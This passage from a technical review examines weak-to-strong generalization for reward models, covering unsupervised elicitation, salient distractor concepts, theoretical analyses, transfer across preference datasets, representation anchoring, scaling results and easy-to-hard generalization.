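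The comparison also depends on the amount of data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, accuracy from training on the supplied labels rose by about 10 points, while the simpler unsupervised methods they tested improved less, did not improve, or collapsed. They suggest that the model learned something new from the larger training runs. If OpenAI's chat data were just as plentiful, part of the strong ceiling's lead in 2023 would also come from something it learned in training, which a student could not recover from its own knowledge. But the effect also appeared on mathematics, so it isn't specific to preferences.

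ICM was also given a test designed so that it was bound to fail. The test assumed a person who likes poems about the sun, and used pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". ICM had to label which poem was better, and the one with "sun" always counted as correct. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in a pretrained model's concept of a good poem favors the sun.

General helpfulness could be salient to the student while one person's or one company's taste is not. For example, a reader's preference for a goldfish poem with a joke about memory may not be salient. But a concept the student would never guess can still be easy to teach if it is simple. A student would probably learn "prefer the poem that mentions the sun" from a few labels, even poor ones. Weak supervision is more likely to struggle with a standard that is both unguessable and complicated, such as a long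 set of annotation guidelines.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They treat the pretrained model as a prior over complete sets of answers. A set with probability 2^−100 under the model takes 100 bits to describe, and the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description. They prove that, among methods that penalize long descriptions, using the prior closest to the source of the correct answers gives the best guarantee of worst-case accuracy. A pretrained model is usually the closest prior available, so the supervision that seems to be missing is already in the pretraining text. On this theory, ICM should work for preferences that people often express in writing and fail for those they don't, as it did for the preference about the sun.

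### When another concept is more salient

Methods meant to elicit a model's factual judgments can also pick up a different concept that is more salient to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels, or labels only from a much easier task. One of their datasets, LIAR, contains political claims labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels are unrelated. All the methods found political leaning when prompted for it, but when prompted for factual correctness, nearly all of them still followed political leaning more closely.

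The same thing happened with comments from news sites. Most methods labeled them by toxicity at least as much as by sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. On GSM8K, when the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two proposed solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

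These results weaken the simple explanation that facts are salient and preferences are not, since whether a claim is true can be less salient than which party would make it. But the evidence is partly circular, because the researchers infer that political leaning is more salient from the fact that the methods found it.

They also didn't test weak-to-strong training, in which labels could steer the student away from the wrong concept. In the toy model, suppose the student initially favors political leaning over truth by 100 nats. If the weak labels are right 75% of the time and unrelated to politics, truth gains about 0.13 nats per example and overtakes political leaning after about 760 examples. The labels would help much less if the supervisor also judged claims by their politics. So a salient distraction should do lasting harm mainly when the supervisor shares it, as may happen if strong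 and weak reward models both favor long replies.

A concept can also be salient when it has no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, such as statements typical of liberals or conservatives. They wanted the methods to be confident about the mathematics but undecided about the value judgments. Some methods ranked the solutions well, but all of them were about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. A student could likewise be confident about pairs that divide annotators, and a test based on one annotator's choice would mark its answers wrong about as often as right.

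### A theory of reward-model learning

Theorists have tried to prove that weak supervision can elicit abilities a student acquired in pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) assumes that the student already has a difficult but widely useful skill, and that the weak teacher supplies an easier, specialized one. The student can end up with both, although too much training on the teacher's labels may make it forget the difficult one. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study reward models. Their student starts with rough information about where to find the specialized skill but still has to learn it.

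They represent a request and a reply as a list of d numbers, x, and assume that the true reward is a sum of K separate parts:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each part depends only on x's position along one direction, θ. One part might reward accuracy and another politeness. For each part, pretraining has given the student a smaller space of s dimensions that contains θ, but the student must still learn which direction in that space is θ. The smaller s is, the less it has left to learn, so s measures how poorly the student represents the concept.

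The supervisor is a small network that has learned one part of the reward almost perfectly. The student is a larger network with a separate group of neurons for each part. The student generates its own replies, nearly all of which must lie within the small space for the part being taught, and the supervisor scores each one. The training algorithm limits the score y to a narrow range, replaces it with y × exp(y), and turns the student's neurons toward directions in which their output matches the transformed score.

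The transformation is essential to the proof. Awano and Suzuki assume a target whose direction is almost undetectable from the raw scores until a neuron already points close to it, so learning from them would start extremely slowly. If the target function is even, meaning that it gives x and −x the same value, the transformed score carries a stronger signal, and a neuron's alignment with the target grows in proportion to its current alignment.

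Their main theorem is that after about s^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and regardless of d, a fixed share of the relevant neurons point almost exactly in the target direction. In their simulation, d was 1,024 and s was 128, so s^1.5 is about 1,450. Their estimate for training a specialized model on correct scores, d²s in this case, is about 130 million. They also prove that the student keeps the directions for other parts of the reward if those parts have more neurons than the target, count for less in the reward, or both.

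In the simulation, the weakly supervised student's target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps if they had a suitable starting point. The neurons for the other part stayed aligned with their own direction at about 1.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores had not finished after 20 million steps, and by then it had turned many of the other part's neurons toward the target. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ordinary fine-tuning drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, while the weakly supervised student drew most of its inputs from the right 128.

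In the theorem, the student beats its supervisor by learning the target while keeping other skills that the supervisor never had. The guarantee on the target itself is limited by the supervisor's error, so the theorem does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor at the task it was taught, which is what the PGR measures. The theorem also requires the supervisor's error to be at most of order 1/√s, or about 0.09 for s = 128. A reward model that picks the right reply 60% of the time is far from meeting that condition.

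Awano and Suzuki also do not analyze the student's final layer, which combines the parts into one score. They note that fitting this layer to the supervisor's scores would push the weights on all the other parts toward zero, because those scores carry no information about them. The student would still have the directions for those parts but would stop using them. They suggest penalizing changes to the final layer as a possible remedy.

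Awano and Suzuki's theory offers an explanation for why generative fine-tuning helped on chat. They suggest that training on the text of the replies concentrates what the student generates on the relevant space, which in their theorem allows more accurate learning. This training might also pull neurons for other skills toward that space and make the student more likely to forget those skills.

The equations apply equally to facts and preferences, since the scores could just as well rate factual accuracy. The theory would explain the 2023 contrast only if preferences occupied a larger space than facts do, with each doubling of s requiring about 2.8 times as many steps. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing how many dimensions of a pretrained model's activations a probe needs to predict SciQ answers and to predict chat preferences. They would first have to add random errors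 to the SciQ labels, because noisier preference labels could otherwise make preferences look like a less salient concept.

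## Transfer of learned preferences to new data, annotators and model sizes

A student that predicts which goldfish poem one group of annotators will choose may have learned something general about good replies, or only the habits of that group. Either would help it equally on a test of more pairs from the same dataset. To find out which it learned, researchers have to change the annotators, the requests or the source of the replies. This matters for the 2023 contrast because pretraining can't teach a student one dataset's conventions.

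### New annotators and new communities

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers left out of training and 72.4% of those made by labelers included in it. Guessing gives 50%, so 19.6 of the 22.4 points above guessing carried over to new labelers. But the new labelers worked for the same company on the same kind of requests, so the test shows little about new data.

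In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on votes in public forums could predict choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. They took pairs of answers to the same post and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The model trained on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, predicted 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 60.2% for the model trained on Quora and 55.1% for the model trained on Reddit.

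A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted chat preferences as well as one trained on votes from the whole network, scoring 62.9%. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one topic to another. The low score for Reddit suggests that they carry over less well between communities, although the forums also differ in how carefully people write and vote.

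### From one preference dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues tested whether weakly supervised reward models transfer between datasets. They paired a 1B-parameter Llama supervisor with an 8B student, and a 1.7B Qwen supervisor with an 8B student. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and the GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained the supervisor, student and ceiling models on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two in its category.

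Transfer could be poor even with good labels. A Llama ceiling model, trained on HelpSteer3's reference labels, was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The accuracy of the student trained on weak labels fell from 75.7% to 54.4%, not far above guessing. Both datasets concern helpfulness, but they have little else in common. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and different people labeled the two datasets under different instructions.

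The researchers' main conclusion is that a student's gain over its supervisor on one dataset may not carry over to another. For example, the Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that data but showed no gain on RAIL. The full results for plain training are more encouraging. In 18 of the 24 transfers, the student beat its supervisor on the dataset it was trained on, and its gain shrank on the new dataset in only seven of those 18. It beat its supervisor on the new dataset in 22 of the 24. The table gives average gains in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

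| Average gain over the weak supervisor | Llama | Qwen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, same dataset | 2.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling, same dataset | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Student, other datasets | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Ceiling, other datasets | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Dividing the student's average gain by the ceiling's gives a pooled PGR of 54% on the same dataset and 68% on the others, both far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues typically found on chat preferences. This is some of the best evidence that weak-to-strong generalization can work on preferences. But the result depends heavily on the models. On the same dataset, the pooled PGR was 84% for Llama and −16% for Qwen. The students had also already been trained as chat assistants, unlike the base models of 2023, and the average gap on the same dataset was only about 2 points.

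Moving to a new dataset lowers accuracy nearly as much for a strong model trained on reference labels as for a student trained on weak labels. Le and colleagues compared both with a strong model trained on the new dataset's own reference labels. On average, the students were 6.4 points behind it, and strong models trained on the old dataset's reference labels were 5.2 points behind. Better supervision on the old dataset would therefore have closed only about 1.2 points of the gap.

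Burns and colleagues tested the 2023 students on held-out comparisons from the data used to train them, so the students did not have to transfer between datasets either. Differences between datasets could have affected them only indirectly, if they learned conflicting standards from the several collections in OpenAI's mixture.

A change of data can also hurt factual tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the supervisor on one type of data and had it label another for the student. The PGR averaged about 2% when the images to be labeled came from new cameras, hospitals or years, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs without such a change. With one pair of models, the PGR for judging sentiment fell from 31% to 11% when the reviews came from new customers. The change barely affected the PGR for preferences, which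 was 22% for chatbots trained on harmlessness labels when the supervisor had learned from helpfulness data and 23% when it had learned from harmlessness data.

That comparison probably makes preference transfer look better than it is. The students in the shifted preference experiment had three times as much training data, and Jeon and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's replies, rather than how well a reward model predicted choices. They also list the same score for the supervisor in both conditions, which is odd for models trained on different data. The image results are clearer, and they suggest that fragile transfer is not unique to preferences.

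### Keeping the student close to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset's weak labels pushes the student away from features it learned in pretraining and toward features that matter only in that dataset. Their remedy is called representation anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the student as it was before training, and penalize the student when its internal activations move away from the copy's. For each reply, the penalty is

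D = average over the reply's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

Here h is the list of d numbers that the student's last layer computes for a token, and h₀ is the frozen copy's list for the same token. The loss for a pair of replies is

L = weak-label loss + λ × (D for the first reply + D for the second)

The student can still move away from the frozen copy, but each movement has to reduce the weak-label loss enough to offset the penalty. Copying a simple habit of the supervisor that requires only a small movement would incur little penalty, so the penalty should protect more against large distortions than against simple shortcuts. The frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time in a typical run, and the researchers discard it afterward.

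Anchoring had the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with plain training, the confidence loss and a method in which the strong model writes reasons to help the weak one label. The 60 comparisons are not independent, because one of the three measures is the student's gain on a new dataset and another is that gain minus any loss on the old one, so the two are identical when there was no loss. On average, anchoring raised the student's gain over its supervisor from 1.2 to 2.3 points on the same dataset and from 2.4 to 3.4 points on the others, nearly matching the ceiling in both cases.

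The researchers used one ceiling for every method, apparently trained without the penalty. A ceiling trained with the penalty might also have improved, in which case some of the gain would be unrelated to weak labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained their students on the text of the replies, because they gave the ceiling the same training.

Simpler restrictions gave part of the benefit of anchoring. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic's data from 1.5 to 3.8 points, and penalizing changes to the model's weights instead of its activations raised it to 4.2, compared with 8.2 for anchoring. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty did better than anchoring. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 stayed below its supervisor on Anthropic's data even with anchoring. The ceiling model trained on reference labels also stayed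 below the supervisor, which suggests that preferences differ between the two datasets.

Le and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the frozen activations of the trained students, using HelpSteer3's reference labels. The probes were 75% accurate on HelpSteer3 for the anchored student and 71% for the plainly trained one. This fits their explanation, since preferences were easier to read from the activations that had moved less. But they did not report a probe on the model before training, so it is unclear whether plain training destroyed information about preferences or only added less of it. The weakest penalty they tried also worked best, although stronger ones kept the student closer to its pretrained state.

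### When the ceiling barely beats the supervisor

The pooled figures above are more reliable than the individual PGR values from the same experiments, some of which are extreme. The PGR of 1,537.5% comes from the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The student scored 89.20%, its supervisor 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. On the 1,222 test pairs, the supervisor was right on about one fewer pair than the ceiling and about 15 fewer than the student. If the ceiling had been right on two fewer pairs, the student's PGR would have been about −1,500%.

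The other extreme, −1,315.4%, comes from Anthropic's helpfulness data and the method with written reasons. The supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling 71.31% and the student 67.63%. The student did badly, scoring 3.4 points below its supervisor, but the PGR is this extreme because the ceiling was only 0.26 points above the supervisor. With a 10-point gap, the same loss would have given a PGR of −34%.

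A large PGR can come from a large change in the student or from a tiny gap below the ceiling. It is useful only alongside the three accuracies and the test set size, which show whether there was a gap worth recovering. Averaging PGR over many datasets does not solve the problem, because one value of 1,537.5% outweighs dozens of ordinary ones. The pooled figures divide the total gain by the total gap, which gives tiny gaps little weight.

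### Larger models trained on the same preferences

If a larger model predicts people's choices no better than a smaller one trained on the same labels, a weak-to-strong experiment with those two models has nothing to recover. Wang, Lin and colleagues studied how much size helps. After choosing Stack Exchange as the best of the forums, they collected about 15 million pairs from it and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They then measured the loss on three types of test:

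- Objective tests pair a right and a wrong answer to a question in mathematics, coding, science or another subject with a checkable answer.
- Adversarial tests pair a good reply with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the point.
- Subjective tests use the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, the trained annotators of HelpSteer2, or GPT-4.

On the adversarial tests, more data helped models of every size. On the objective tests, it helped the largest model on all of them, the middle one on some and the smallest on none. On the subjective tests, more data did not steadily help any of the models. The smallest model was clearly worse than the other two, but the largest, with 72 billion parameters, did about as well as the middle one, which is a tenth of its size.

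The researchers suggest that the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and AI judges behind the subjective tests still favored long, heavily formatted replies. To check this, Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted a formula that combines the model's score with the differences in length and formatting, so that a model was no longer penalized for ignoring them. The largest model then beat the middle one on the human choices, but not on GPT-4's.

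Style explains only part of the plateau. More training data still did not help after the correction, and the researchers leave open why. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, so style cannot be the main reason for the lack of progress there. The researchers think the forum's voters and the subjective tests may conflict in other ways that are harder to measure.

The larger models did become better at predicting votes on held-out pairs from the forum. The plateau appeared when a model that had learned one community's preferences had to predict other people's, so it is not a general limit on learning preferences. A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without training on the forum data first. Without the forum training, moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters changed accuracy as follows, before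 any correction for style.

| Preference data used for training | Chatbot Arena choices | Right answers, MMLU-Pro | Right answers, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 62.1% to 62.2% | 63.2% to 70.0% | 70.8% to 69.7% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 60.9% to 62.1% | 65.5% to 72.1% | 71.6% to 72.6% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 65.5% to 67.6% | 67.6% to 78.5% | 78.8% to 79.1% |

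Increasing model size helped much more on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, than on Chatbot Arena or MATH. It hardly helped on either of those two, even though MATH problems have definite answers. The format does not explain these differences, because all three tests ask which of two replies is better. The benefit of size seems to depend on whether the larger model knows more about the task, and only partly on whether the task is subjective.

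When forum training came first, the larger model's advantage on Chatbot Arena grew from 0.2 to 1.7 points for HelpSteer2 and from 1.2 to 2.9 points for UltraFeedback. The larger model had evidently learned something about chat preferences from the forum that showed up once it also trained on chat data.

Every model in these experiments was trained on the original labels rather than a weaker model's, so they are not weak-to-strong experiments, but they do show how large the gap between a supervisor and a ceiling would be. With UltraFeedback and no forum training, one more point of student accuracy would add about 0.83 to the PGR on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.15 on MMLU-Pro. The photograph experiment showed that a narrow gap does not by itself make the PGR low, so it does not explain the 10% PGR from 2023.

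### From easy questions to hard ones

Transfer is also a problem for factual tasks. People can label easy questions correctly but not the hardest ones, so developers would like a model trained on easy questions to do well on hard ones. This differs from a weak-to-strong experiment, where the labels cover the whole task but include mistakes. Labels from real supervisors are both incomplete and sometimes wrong.

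Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) was usually between 70% and 100%. Ten high-school questions with answers helped the model on college science questions about as much as ten college questions did. The SGR fell to 57% when the examples were third-grade science questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which fits the salience explanation. They also suggest that the rule the examples convey, to answer truthfully, is the same at every level of difficulty.

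These percentages use the strong model without examples as the baseline, whereas PGR uses a weak supervisor, so the two are not comparable. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% without examples, 78% with easy examples and 80% with hard ones. The SGR is 80%, but the same calculation starting from the weak supervisor would give 90%.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators on the three easiest of five levels of competition mathematics problems, then used them to choose among solutions at all five levels. The evaluators remained useful on the harder levels. When they were used to weigh 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the whole test, compared with 46.0% from a plain majority vote among 256 solutions. The researchers argue that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so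 the ability to judge carries over better to harder problems. Reward models also judge solutions, so this study is the more relevant of the two for preferences. Sun and colleagues did not report a ratio like PGR because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on all levels.

More recent results are less optimistic. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by how models perform instead of by school grade or human opinion. They used the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted the formula

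P(model is right) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model and a question in place of two replies. They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped less as the test level got further from the training level, and models tested far from it sometimes did worse than before training. Human measures of difficulty were mostly unrelated to the fitted ones, so an "easy" set in the earlier studies may have included many questions that are hard for models.

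The newer study does not quite contradict the older ones. Kordi and colleagues compared each model with its own accuracy before training and left out the results for models trained and tested on the same difficulty level. The study therefore has no measure of how much training on hard questions would have helped on hard questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any level made almost no difference at any level, which could mean that the models had nothing left to gain. The models had also learned to follow instructions beforehand, so they needed examples less than a base model does.

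Transfer also seems to depend on the training method. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained models on planning problems up to a certain size and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning on example solutions improved performance on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning improved it most. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers, so they may have tested the method that transfers least well.

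### Easy preference pairs and close calls

An easy preference pair has a clear winner. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) defines one preference as stronger than another if the difference in reward between its two replies is larger. Annotators' numerical ratings are an unreliable measure of preference strength because people use the scale differently. A pair can also look close because people hold strong and opposite views, as some readers might about the goldfish poems.

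Several studies have found that chatbots learn better from clear pairs, in which one reply is much better than the other. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two replies' ratings. Training on the pairs with the largest differences produced the best chatbots, and training on those with the smallest produced the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar result for pairs selected from 200 replies to each request using a reward model's scores. But these studies measured the quality of the chatbot, which may depend little on close calls, and did not test whether a reward model trained on clear pairs could predict the close ones.

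On forum data, the vote gap between the two answers in a pair made little difference. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained one model on pairs that differed by one or two votes and another on pairs that differed by at least 11. The first correctly predicted 63.1% of Chatbot Arena choices and the second 62.5%. Training on the larger gaps gave better results on one of the other benchmarks and worse results on another. However, the vote gap is a crude measure of how clearly people preferred one answer, because an answer that thousands of people read can lead by 11 votes with only slightly more support than its rival.

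Clear pairs might teach a model little about close ones. Suppose people score replies on accuracy and humor, with an accuracy advantage worth 3 points and a humor advantage worth 0.5. The more accurate reply then wins 97% of the time if it is also funnier and 92% of the time if it is less funny. When two replies are equally accurate, the funnier one wins 62% of the time. Because humor barely affects the result when accuracy differs, a model would need five or six times as many of these clear pairs as close pairs to learn the value of humor equally well.

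If easy and hard science questions share one rule, as Hase and colleagues suggest, training on the easy ones may help with the hard ones. But a close call between two poems about goldfish may depend on considerations that never came up when one reply was a poem and the other a refusal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers some support for this. It fitted a separate scoring layer to the same frozen language model for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Large differences in reward were not enough for good accuracy, because the training comparisons also had to be well connected to the kind of replies in the test.

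If weak supervisors are reliable mainly on clear pairs, students will have to generalize from those to close ones, and poor transfer would lower the PGR. No study covered here tests this directly. HelpSteer2 would allow a test, because its annotators' grades separate pairs where one reply is much better from pairs where it is only slightly better. Researchers could train one reward model on the clear pairs and another on an equal number of close ones, then compare the two on held-out close pairs. Repeating this with easy and hard science questions, written as pairs of right and wrong answers, would show whether preferences transfer less well than factual judgments.
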